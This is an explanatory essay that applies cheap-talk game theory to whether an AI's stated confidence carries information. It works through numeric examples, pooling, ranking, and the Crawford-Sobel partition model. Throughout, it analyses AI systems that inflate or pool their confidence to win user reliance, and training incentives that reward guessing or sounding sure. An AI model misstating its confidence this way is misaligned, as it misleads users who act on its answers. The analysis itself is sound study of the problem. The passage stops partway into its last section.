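# Whether an AI's stated confidence is informative when confidence statements are costless

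## What a costless confidence statement is, and what makes one informative

A confidence statement is a number or phrase an AI system uses to indicate how likely its answer is to be right, such as "I am 90% sure" or "this is only a guess". Developers can also compute a confidence from the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words, and the two can disagree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may have well-calibrated internal probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Users usually see only the statement, and they often have to act before they can find out whether the answer was right. Economists have spent four decades studying people in this position, who listen to an informed party that faces no penalty for what it says and may benefit from being believed.

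In game theory terms, the AI is the sender, the party that knows something and speaks, and the user is the receiver, the party that listens and acts. The AI's confidence statements are cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". Producing "90%" takes no more effort than producing "40%", the AI owes the user nothing if the answer is wrong, and the user cannot check the number on receiving it. Even after learning whether one answer was right, the user can conclude little about the number, since an honest sender is wrong one time in ten when it states 90%.

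Statements that are free to make can still be worth something, and Farrell and Rabin call it a verbal confusion to conclude otherwise. Talk affects payoffs indirectly, through how listeners respond to it. If a misled user would make a choice that is also bad for the sender, the sender has a reason to be truthful even when the statement carries no fee or fine.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an AI answers a long series of questions. Half are easy for it, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. Only the AI knows which is which. The user sees the answer and the confidence statement and decides whether to rely on the answer. Relying earns her 3 if the answer is right and costs her 7 if it is wrong; not relying earns nothing. If the chance of a right answer is *p*, relying is worth on average

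3*p* − 7(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 7,

which is positive only when *p* is above 70%. Relying on an easy question is therefore worth 2 and relying on a hard one loses 3.

An honest AI states 90% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones. The user relies on its answers to the easy half, ignores its answers to the hard half, and earns an average of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 point per question. Without the confidence statements, she knows only the average chance that an answer is correct, 65%. Relying on the answers would then lose her an average of half a point per question, so she ignores them and earns nothing. Honest statements are therefore worth 1 point per question to her. No other way of stating confidence could be worth more, because the AI knows only whether a question is easy or hard.

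*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a similar set-up. An AI agent draws easy or hard tasks and reports high or low confidence, and the user either pays a fee to delegate the task or does it herself at greater cost. Unlike the example, the model has repeated rounds and a user who is unsure how honest and how able the agent is. As in the example, the agent knows its own chances of success exactly, so any distortion in its reports must come from incentives rather than ignorance.

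### Why babbling is always possible

A pattern of speaking and listening is an equilibrium if neither side gains by changing its behavior alone. In a babbling equilibrium, the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows, and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and the example shows why.

Suppose the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to say "90%" or "40%". The chance that its answer is right is then 65% whichever number it states, so the user learns nothing from the statement and does best never to rely on the answer. Because she ignores the statements and they are all costless, the AI gets the same outcome whatever it says and gains nothing by switching to honest numbers. The user also gains nothing by starting to listen while the AI chooses its statements at random.

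That argument holds whatever the AI wants, even if its interests match the user's perfectly, so the existence of a babbling equilibrium proves little about real statements. Farrell and Rabin go further and call babbling absurd when the two sides share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie, because the listener would have to treat plain words as noise for no reason. Showing that confidence statements are uninformative requires showing that no informative equilibrium exists alongside the babbling one, and the AI's interests do affect whether one exists.

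### Calibrated, informative, discriminating

People who praise or criticise an AI's confidence often confuse calibration, informativeness and discrimination. A sender is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. A statement is informative if it gives a reader who knows the sender's habits reason to change their estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Discrimination is how much stated confidence differs between right and wrong answers.

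The second definition draws on work about signals in general. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) follow the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who holds that a signal carries information about a state of the world when the probability of that state, given the signal, differs from its probability without it. This depends only on the base rates and the sender's rule for choosing signals, so a signal can carry information even if the receiver doesn't use it sensibly or the words don't have their dictionary meaning. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and an employer who knew the code would learn just as much.

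Four habits of speaking, applied to the example, show that a confidence statement can have some of the properties without the others. A credulous user takes the number at face value, while a sophisticated user knows the habit and corrects for it.

| Habit | States on easy / hard | Gap between stated and actual accuracy | Mean confidence when right minus when wrong | Worth to sophisticated user | Worth to credulous user |
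|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% / 40% | 0 points | 27 points | 1 | 1 |
| Always states its average | 65% / 65% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Adds ten points | 100% / 50% | 10 points | 27 points | 1 | 1 |
| Swaps the two numbers | 40% / 90% | 50 points | −27 points | 1 | −1.5 |

The AI that always states 65% is perfectly calibrated, since 65% of its answers are right, but its statement is useless because it doesn't help a reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The AI that adds ten points is never calibrated, yet a reader who knows about the habit can subtract ten and recover the true probabilities. The credulous user is unharmed in this example only by luck. If the hard questions had carried a 65% chance, she would have heard 75%, relied on the answers, and lost half a point each time. The swapped numbers are the "swordfish" case. A reader who knows about the swap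 can recover all the information, although the numbers mislead anyone who takes them literally. Discrimination is negative here because it is calculated from the numbers as stated.

The 27 points are the gap between the average confidence of honest statements on right answers, about 75%, and on wrong ones, about 47%. These averages follow from the AI getting 65 of every 100 questions right, 45 of them easy, and 35 wrong, 30 of them hard. Researchers more often report discrimination as AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting half. Honest statements score about 0.77, and so do those of the AI that adds ten points, because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. Always stating 65% scores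 0.5, the same as chance.

Forecasting theory has long distinguished calibration from informativeness. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine weather that alternates between rain and dry days. One forecaster states 100% before rain and 0% before dry days, another states 50% every day, and both are calibrated. A third, who states 75% before rain and 25% before dry days, is miscalibrated but sorts the days perfectly. Foster and Hart use the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. It is exactly the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases given the same forecast. Relabeling the forecasts changes only the calibration part, as long as different forecasts keep different labels. In the running example, the honest AI scores 0.165, the one that adds ten points scores 0.175,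 and the calibrated but useless one scores 0.2275, so an inflated statement can beat a calibrated one even on a score that penalizes miscalibration.

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models asked for a percentage report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, so their statements carry almost no information. Training can improve calibration without making stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures this separation, did not rise because the model had only shifted its statements among a few high values. Between an easier and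 a harder mathematics test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and a signal from behavioural consensus had almost the same calibration error, 0.036 and 0.043, but the consensus signal did more than twice as well at separating right answers from wrong ones, though the pooled comparison used different questions for each signal.

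The opposite case, a miscalibrated but readable statement, also occurs. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed language models a number between 0 and 1 and gave them a payoff that favoured a response somewhat above it. With ordinary prompts, the models mostly announced the true number plus their bias, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it. The number was not a confidence, but the models inflated it in the same way as the AI that adds ten points.

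Frontier models vary a good deal in how far they are from the honest row. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 of them and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than 0.1875, the Brier score for guessing blindly among four options and stating 25% confidence every time.

### Who the sender is

The sender could be the model, which produces an answer and a confidence number for each question, or the developer, who shaped that behaviour beforehand by choosing the training data, rewards and tests. The user's calculation is the same either way, but the sender's payoff is different. It is the rewards that training attached to the outputs if the sender is the model, and income and standing if the sender is the developer. These payoffs can diverge, since a developer may want honest confidence and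 still reward something else by accident.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe such an accident. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that says "I don't know" when unsure will therefore score below an otherwise similar model that always guesses, and developers who optimise for test scores end up with the model that guesses. In a talk of the same title, co-author Santosh Vempala proposed giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative mark for a wrong one, with the size of the penalty set by how confident the model should be before it answers. The user's payoffs of 3, 0 and −7 have the same shape. Human ratings may have a similar effect to the tests. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones,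 so training on their preferences rewards sounding knowledgeable.

None of this requires a model to intend to deceive, or to intend anything. The philosopher David Lewis first described signalling games between two rational agents, and Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. Shea and colleagues explain that the analysis requires only that the consequences of a signal feed back on the rule that produced it. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, use a very simple learning algorithm as the sender. It keeps a table of how much reward each message has brought in each situation and sends the messages with higher rewards more often. When it is rewarded for higher actions than the receiver would choose, it keeps drifting towards messages that overstate, although the table contains nothing about what the receiver believes. Arghal and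 colleagues make the same point about commercial AI, where an objective that rewards engagement or revenue "need not be malicious or explicitly designed".

Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that an AI adviser's statements are cheap talk because the adviser speaks after seeing the case and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. One possible objection is that a trained model is a fixed rule, so its developer has in effect committed to a way of speaking, and the exchange is no longer cheap talk. Their argument still seems right for most users today, who cannot inspect the rule and may not notice when an update replaces it.

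A sender can inflate its confidence only if it has some lower confidence to start from, and overconfidence alone does not show that it does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that merely noisy estimates of their own accuracy would also produce. Measurements of models' internals provide better evidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75 for a calibrated confidence measure derived from the internals. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise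 attributes the poor statements to a failure to read out information the models already hold. So the sender often has information about its accuracy that it does not pass on, though a faulty readout would explain this as well as a motive would.

### Three views

There are three main views on whether a costless statement can be informative when the sender may gain from reliance, and each assumes a different payoff for the sender. The first is that the statement is empty, because an AI that gains whenever the user relies on it will say whatever wins reliance, on hard and easy questions alike, and a user who understands this stops listening. The second is that the statement stays informative because the AI or its developer also loses when a user relies on a wrong answer, for instance because she cancels her subscription. The third is that the sender's and user's interests partly conflict, so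 the AI will inflate its confidence, but in a way an experienced user can correct for. Much therefore depends on what the sender gains from reliance on a wrong answer and whether overstating hurts it later. The views also differ on whether users know the sender's habits well enough to correct for them, and on the form the inflation takes. A user can still tell easy questions from hard ones if the AI adds ten points to every confidence statement, but not if it adds fifty points only on the hard ones and so says "90%" every time.

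## The case that the statement says nothing

Suppose the AI in the running example gains 1 whenever the user relies on an answer and nothing when she doesn't, whether or not the answer is right. Economists say such a sender has transparent motives, because everyone knows it wants the same thing in every case. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the examples of salespeople who earn more on some products, politicians who want to be elected and lawyers who want a favourable ruling. The sceptic about confidence statements thinks AI systems have transparent motives too.

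### The pooling argument

If the user starts out trusting the AI and relies more often on answers that come with "90%" than on answers that come with "40%", the AI gains more by saying "90%" whether the question is hard or easy, so it says "90%" every time. A sophisticated user works this out and can go only by the average accuracy of 65%, which is too low to make relying on the AI worthwhile. She stops relying on it and loses the 1 point per question that she gained from honest statements.

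Suppose that, in some pattern of speaking and listening, at least one statement sometimes leads the user to rely on the AI's answer. The AI will then use only the statements that lead to reliance most often. The user must therefore be willing to rely on the answer after every statement the AI uses, so the answers must be right at least 70% of the time after each one. But this is impossible, because the answers are right only 65% of the time overall, so no statement can lead the user to rely on the AI. Guo and Shmaya (2021) give this proof in *Costly miscalibration* for a seller promoting a product, as the special case of their model in which miscalibration carries no penalty.

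The proof shows that the statements can't change what the user does, which is a little weaker than showing that they carry no information. For example, the AI could say "40%" on a fifth of the hard questions and "90%" on everything else. Answers marked "90%" would then be right about 68% of the time. That would raise the user's estimate, but not enough to make her rely on the answer, so the AI would lose nothing by being partly honest. The statements carry no information at all if reliance comes in degrees, for instance if she checks an answer less carefully the more she trusts it. Any statement that raised her estimate would then make her rely on the answer more, so the AI would attach it to every answer. In equilibrium, every statement therefore has to leave her estimate at exactly 65%.

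How much the user loses depends on how often the AI is right. If 80% of the questions are easy, average accuracy is 80%, and a user who learns nothing from the statements does best by relying on every answer, which earns her 10 × 0.8 − 7 = 1.0 point per question. Honest statements would let her skip the hard questions and earn 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of easy questions, in points per question.

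| Easy questions | Average accuracy | Earned with honest statements | Earned when every answer gets "90%" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 65% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 70% | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 1.9 | 1.75 | 0.15 |

The loss is largest when average accuracy is 70%, because the user is then most in doubt without help. It shrinks as the AI gets better, since there are fewer hard questions to warn her about.

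When half the questions are easy, pooling hurts the AI as well as the user. The user would rely on half the AI's answers if its statements were honest, but relies on none if it always says "90%". The AI would gain if it could commit to honesty beforehand, but once it faces a hard question and a user who is listening, it does better by saying "90%". When 80% of the questions are easy, the user relies on every answer, so the AI would gain nothing by committing. An AI of this kind therefore has no reason to make its confidence believable once it is accurate enough for people to rely on it anyway. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, when the number of possibilities is finite, the sender in almost every case either gets its best possible outcome from cheap talk or would gain from being able to commit itself.

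### Why a finer scale does not help

Replacing the choice between "90%" and "40%" with a scale in tenths of a percent, or with a paragraph of careful caveats, would not make the AI's statements informative. The proof holds however many statements the AI can choose from and however many grades of difficulty it can tell apart. If some new wording increased reliance, the AI would use it on hard questions as well, and it would soon mean 65%, like every other statement.

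Asking "are you sure?" doesn't help either. Lipnowski and Ravid show that any payoff a sender with transparent motives can get from a back-and-forth conversation, however long, it can also get from a single message. The listener can sometimes gain from a longer conversation, but not in the running example, where the AI's payoff is how often the user relies on it. With half the questions easy, she never relies on it in any single-message equilibrium. A longer conversation doesn't change that, so she still earns nothing.

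### What the argument assumes

The sceptic assumes that the AI gains when the user relies on its answer even when the answer is wrong, that nothing the AI says now affects how anyone treats it later, and that the user knows the AI's motive and takes it into account.

Many users probably don't reason like this, but that does little to make the statement informative. A credulous user who hears "90%" every time relies on every answer and loses half a point per question. The AI has more reason to inflate its confidence with her than with a sophisticated user, and its "90%" still means 65%. The assumption of no later consequences is an idealisation, since people use the same AI repeatedly. It is most accurate where users rarely find out whether an answer was right, or find out too late to connect the error with what the AI said.

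The assumption about the AI's gain seems the most open to doubt. Developers train models largely on tests that reward right answers and on ratings from people, and neither rewards reliance itself. A company that sells subscriptions may also lose something when a customer acts on a wrong answer. Still, the sceptic can assume less than in the example. The AI will pool as long as it gains on balance from reliance on a hard question, even if it gains less from wrong answers than from right ones.

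### Ranking answers instead of rating them

A better reply to the sceptic works even if all of these assumptions are true. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, consider experts who want to exaggerate about everything, such as a professor who would like all her students to be hired. Nobody has reason to believe her when she calls a single student excellent. But she can credibly say that one student is better than another, because ranking one higher means ranking the other lower. The economists Baliga and Morris had earlier shown that no cheap talk is possible about a single yes-or-no decision if the informed side always wants a yes. Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that this result doesn't extend to several decisions at once.

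Suppose the user asks two questions together, and the AI states only which answer it is surer of, tossing a coin if it is equally sure of both. At least one of the questions is easy in three pairs out of four, so the answer it puts first is right

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 40% = 77.5%

of the time. The other answer comes from an easy question only if both questions are easy, which happens in one pair out of four, so it is right 52.5% of the time. The user relies on the first answer, ignores the second, and earns 10 × 0.775 − 7 = 0.75 per pair. Honest percentages would have earned her 2 per pair, and pooling nothing.

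She relies on exactly one answer, whichever the AI ranks first, so the AI gains nothing by misranking them. It also does better than under pooling, where she relied on neither. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that honest ranking is an equilibrium, however much the sender wants to exaggerate, provided that the items look alike to both parties beforehand and the sender doesn't prefer that the worse ones be chosen.

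Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that when the items are independent, a complete ranking comes arbitrarily close to revealing everything the expert knows as the list gets longer, because a place near the top of a very long list indicates almost exactly how good an item is. In the running example, ranking answers in pairs gives the user 0.38 points per question, ranking ten at a time gives 0.69, and a hundred at a time gives 0.90, compared with 1 for honest percentages.

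The AI would prefer a partial ranking to a complete one, however. Chakraborty and Harbaugh imagine an employer who hires any student whose expected quality is above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely. If a professor ranks three students from best to worst, the employer expects qualities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and hires one. If she names the best two without saying which is better, he expects 0.625 from each and hires both. They suggest this may be why some good universities inflate grades or withhold them from employers. An AI with ten answers can do the same by naming the eight it is most confident in, in no particular order. Those eight are right 71% of the time, just enough for the user to rely on all of them.

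| What the AI states about ten answers | Answers she relies on | Earned per question |
|---|---|---|
| "90%" on every answer | 0 | 0 |
| Its eight surest, in no order | 8 | 0.09 |
| A complete ranking | 5 | 0.69 |
| An honest percentage on each | 5 on average | 1.00 |

Every row except the last is an equilibrium. The AI prefers the unordered list and the user prefers the complete ranking, and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach. If the AI's interface forces it to rank every answer, the user is much better off.

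Language models seem able to make such comparisons. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, asked five models from 2023 and 2024 which of two questions they were more confident of having answered correctly, and turned many such choices into scores with the methods used to rank chess players. They then measured how accurate each model was when allowed to withhold the answers it was least sure of, averaged over every possible rate of withholding. The scores from comparisons beat directly stated confidence by 3.5% on average over 14 sets of questions. Direct statements could be very coarse. In earlier work, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of all questions. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the gain to comparisons being easier to make than absolute judgements. The results support the idea that models have a ranking to report, but they don't show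 whether models would report it honestly if they were rewarded for being relied on, because nothing in the experiment rewarded that.

### Where ranking stops working

A ranking shows which of an AI's answers are more likely to be right than others, but not how likely any of them is to be right. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a stock analyst whose stocks all depend partly on the direction of the market. Even an endless ranking would show how each stock compares with the rest but reveal nothing about the market. Similarly, if a user's questions all come from a field the AI knows poorly, they may all be hard, and even the top-ranked answer might be right only 40% of the time. The user has to learn the AI's general accuracy from somewhere else. If she has only one question, there is nothing to rank. Adding a second question whose answer she doesn't need won't help, because the AI loses nothing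 by ranking that one last.

Ranking may also fail to change her decisions. If 80% of questions are easy, the second answer in a pair is right 72% of the time, so she relies on both and earns what she would have earned with no statement. And the AI can sometimes gain by misranking because of what she already knows. If it expects her to recognise one answer as right and rely on it whatever its rank, it does better to rank the other first.

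The most serious difficulty is that the AI may gain more from reliance on one answer than on another. Suppose it gains 1 if the user relies on answer A but 1.2 if she relies on answer B, perhaps because B recommends something its developer sells. If she always relied on the answer ranked first, the AI would put B first in every pair, and the ranking would be uninformative. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's later paper, *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, proves that some believable comparison survives even when the stakes are very unequal, as long as the listener knows them, because she can discount the option the sender favours. In this example, the user could rely on A whenever it comes first but on B only five times out of six. The AI would then expect 1.2 × 5/6 = 1 from ranking B first, the same as from ranking A first.

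She will waver in this way only if B is right exactly 70% of the time when it comes first. The AI can achieve this by putting A first when only A is easy and in half the pairs where both are easy, and B first otherwise. A is then right 90% of the time when it comes first, and she still earns 0.75 per pair. But B is also right 70% of the time when it comes first if the AI breaks ties at random and puts B first in half the pairs where only A is easy, and then she earns 0.125 per pair. The AI is indifferent between these two strategies, so its motives give her no reason to expect the one that is better for her.

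People behave roughly as this theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment from Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, some participants acted as experts and recommended one of two options to a listener, who could also reject both. When one option paid the expert more, experts recommended it more often and listeners accepted it less often. When listeners didn't know whether the expert was biased, biased experts lied more, and unbiased experts pushed the opposite option to look trustworthy. Most experts were also somewhat reluctant to lie, which helps communication, but an AI may not share that reluctance.

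In theory, a user's uncertainty about the AI's stakes does more damage than the stakes themselves. Suppose the AI gains 1.01 from one answer and 1 from the other, and the user can't tell which is which. The AI will always put the 1.01 answer first, so the order looks random to her and each answer is right 65% of the time. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, describe a general proof that slight uncertainty of this kind destroys every informative equilibrium of the type found in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*. In their appendix, Chakraborty and Harbaugh conclude that communication survives if the listener considers only a few sets of motives possible and the sender knows about a larger number of separate matters. Users of a commercial AI seem closer to the first case, since they know little about what its training rewarded.

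The ranking is so fragile because the AI has no positive reason to be honest. As *Robust Communication* (2025) explains, a sender with transparent motives must be indifferent between all the messages it uses in equilibrium, so any small extra motive can decide which one it sends. An AI rewarded for long conversations might slightly prefer the user to rely on wrong answers, if they lead to more follow-up questions, and would then put the weaker answer first. But a small motive for accuracy can make the ranking honest. If the AI gets a bonus of 0.05 whenever an answer the user relies on is right, putting an easy answer ahead of a hard one gains it (0.9 − 0.4) × 0.05 = 0.025. This outweighs the 0.01 from the hidden stake, so the AI ranks honestly whenever the order matters to the user. The same bonus does not make the AI honest when it gives a percentage for a single answer, because reliance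 on a hard question would still be worth 1.02 to it and it would still say "90%".

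## The case that shared interests make it informative

Farrell and Rabin give a simple case in which costless talk deserves belief. Sally applies to a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one. She knows how able she is, but the company doesn't. The undemanding job would bore her if she is able, and the demanding one would overwhelm her if she isn't. Misleading the company would put her in the wrong job, so she tells the truth and the company believes her. If she wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, her claim would be uninformative, like that of the sceptic's AI.

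An AI can be in Sally's position without sharing the user's interests exactly. Suppose the AI in the running example still gains 1 when the user relies on an answer, but also loses 2 if that answer is wrong. Reliance is then worth 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 to the AI on an easy question and 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 on a hard one. The AI does best by stating 90% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and the user does best by believing it. The same is true for any loss between 1.67 and 10. With a smaller loss, the AI would gain from reliance on hard questions too, and with a larger one, it would lose from reliance even on easy ones.

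When an AI's answers are either 40% or 90% likely to be right, honesty is easy to sustain because the AI can exaggerate only by passing off a 40% answer as a 90% one. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) shows that full honesty eventually can no longer be sustained if the possible states become more finely graded while the conflict of interest stays fixed. An AI's chance of being right can take any value, so it can always exaggerate slightly.

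### The model

The standard analysis of this problem is by Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. To apply it here, let *x* be the chance that the answer is right. The AI knows *x*, and the user knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After hearing the AI's statement, she chooses a degree of reliance *a*, also between 0 and 1, for instance by deciding how much of her work to rest on the answer unchecked. She wants her reliance to match the chance of a right answer, and the AI wants it to be higher by an amount *b*, which both sides know:

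user's loss = (*a* − *x*)²
AI's loss = (*a* − *x* − *b*)²

If *b* is 0.12 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the AI does best when the user treats the answer as 62% likely to be right, whereas the sceptic's AI does best when she treats it as certain.

Exact percentages can't be believable in this model. If the user took them at face value, the AI would add 12 points. If she subtracted 12 points, it would add 24, and so on. Farrell and Rabin warn against concluding that talk must fail, because the argument assumes that a statement must have a precise meaning. If the user distinguishes only a few statements, the next one up may exaggerate more than the AI wants.

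Suppose there are two statements, "doubtful" for chances below some boundary *t* and "likely" for chances above it. The user treats "doubtful" as the average chance below the boundary, *t*/2, and "likely" as the average above it, (1 + *t*)/2. For the boundary to hold, an AI whose chance is exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two statements. The reliance it wants, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two levels:

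*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.12, the boundary between "doubtful" and "likely" is at 26%, and the user takes "doubtful" to mean 13% and "likely" to mean 63%. For an AI with a 20% chance of being right, the ideal reliance is 32%. "Doubtful" produces reliance 19 points too low and "likely" produces reliance 31 points too high, so the AI says "doubtful". For an AI with a 30% chance, the ideal is 42%, which is closer to 63% than to 13%, so it says "likely".

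The same condition applies at every boundary when there are more statements. If *t*ⱼ₋₁, *t*ⱼ and *t*ⱼ₊₁ are neighbouring boundaries, it simplifies to

*t*ⱼ₊₁ − *t*ⱼ = (*t*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ₋₁) + 4*b*,

so each range of chances is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* statements and a lowest range of width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this sum must equal 1. The lowest range has a positive width only if

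2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The user can tell apart at most *N* statements, where *N* is the largest whole number that satisfies this condition. The boundaries are at *t*ⱼ = *jw* + 2*j*(*j* − 1)*b*, where *w* is the width of the lowest range. For *b* = 0.04, four statements are possible, since 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.04 = 0.96 is less than 1, but five are not, since 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.04 = 1.6. The lowest range is (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01 wide, which puts the boundaries at 1%, 18% and 51%.

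Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate the boundaries for the four smaller values of *b* in the table. The last column compares the user's average loss with what it would be if she heard nothing and always chose 50%.

| *b* | Most statements | Boundaries | How the user reads them | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2%, 9%, 19%, 33%, 51%, 74% | 1%, 5%, 14%, 26%, 42%, 63%, 87% | 96% |
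| 0.04 | 4 | 1%, 18%, 51% | 0.5%, 9.5%, 34.5%, 75.5% | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 1%, 35% | 1%, 18%, 67% | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 26% | 13%, 63% | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 50% | 0% |

A scale of two plain phrases avoids more than half the loss, even when the AI wants 12 percentage points too much reliance. But a scale with many usable levels requires almost no conflict of interest. For ten levels, the excess reliance the AI wants, *b*, would have to be below 0.0056, or about half a percentage point.

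### Why coarse phrases can be credible

Wolitzky's lecture proves that every equilibrium of this model divides the chances into ranges, and that there can't be many of them because the levels of reliance must be well apart. For any two levels, there is a chance *x* at which the AI is indifferent between them. The reliance it wants there, *x* + *b*, is halfway between the two. The AI makes the lower statement only when its chance is below *x*, so the user's reliance after hearing it is also below *x*, and therefore more than *b* below the halfway point. The two levels must then be more than 2*b* apart. With *b* = 0.12, that is 24 percentage points, so "80%" and "85%" can't lead to different degrees of reliance.

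The AI may still state exact numbers. Whenever its chance of being right is above 26%, it could pick any figure between 27% and 100% at random, and a sophisticated user would treat all of them as 63%. However exact the figures are, she can draw only a few distinctions between them.

The upper ranges are always the widest, so a claim of confidence is less informative than an admission of doubt. When *b* is 0.04, the statement the user reads as 9.5% covers chances from 1% to 18%, while the highest statement covers 51% to 100%. The user can trust a low statement more because the AI had a motive not to make it.

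Coarse statements also hurt the AI. Its average loss is always the user's plus *b*², so with *b* = 0.12 it loses 0.0496 per question under the two-statement equilibrium. It would lose only 0.0144 if it could be perfectly honest and have the user believe it. Both sides therefore prefer the equilibrium with the most statements. Equilibria with fewer statements also exist, including babbling. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

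Wolitzky describes an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting the most informative equilibrium. They suppose that a sender with an upward bias can always credibly confess to the worst case, because nobody would suspect it of doing so for gain. An AI that knows its answer is wrong would like reliance of 12%. Babbling gives it 50%, so it would rather confess and get 0%. The two-statement equilibrium gives it 13%, so it has no reason to confess. In this model, only the equilibrium with the most statements removes the reason to confess.

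### When the AI overrates itself

So far we have assumed that the AI knows its exact chance of being right. If it sincerely overestimates that chance by ten points on every answer, and the user knows this, the result is the same as if *b* were 0.10, because the AI wants her reliance to match its own estimate, which is ten points above hers. Even though the AI means well, she can't believe its exact percentages, because it will try to offset the points she subtracts by stating higher ones.

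Kawamura (2013), in *Confidence and Competence in Communication*, studies a different kind of overconfidence, in which a sender overrates how good its information is. Suppose the AI believes its estimates are always correct, while the user thinks they are correct 80% of the time and otherwise pure noise. If the AI honestly reports 90%, she adjusts towards the 50% average and relies on the answer at 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The AI wants her to rely on it at 90%, so it states 100%. Similarly, it states 0% when its estimate is 10%. Full honesty therefore fails even when *b* is zero and the two sides want the same thing.

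A choice between only two statements, "more likely right than wrong" and "more likely wrong than right", remains informative however large the disagreement, because there is no more extreme statement to choose. As the overconfidence becomes extreme, communication shrinks to roughly this choice.

Slight overconfidence can help when the AI also wants too much reliance. On a doubtful answer, its bias pushes it to overstate and its overconfidence pushes it to understate, so the two partly cancel. Suppose *b* is 0.12 and the user thinks the AI's estimates are correct 80% of the time. If the AI agrees with her, Kawamura's formula puts the boundary between two statements at 20%. If the AI thinks its estimates are correct 90% of the time, the boundary moves to 26%, which is better for her because a boundary at 50% would be the most useful. Kawamura proves that slight overconfidence helps the receiver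 whenever the sender is biased but informative communication is still possible.

An underconfident sender can be more informative when it has fewer statements to choose from. In one of Kawamura's examples, the sender and receiver want the same thing and the receiver fully trusts the sender's information, but the sender thinks it is correct only 55% of the time. If three statements are available, the sender chooses the middle one, which amounts to "I'm not sure", 83% of the time, and the receiver avoids 42% of her loss. If she allows only two statements, she avoids 75%. A user with an overcautious AI may therefore learn more by asking it to choose between "probably right" and "probably wrong".

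### When the AI has no idea

An AI may also state its confidence when it has no information about whether its answer is right. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a speaker indifferent to the truth does more harm than a liar. The paper adds to the standard model a small chance that the sender is uninformed and only wants the receiver's action to be as high, or as low, as possible. The receiver can't tell which kind of sender she faces.

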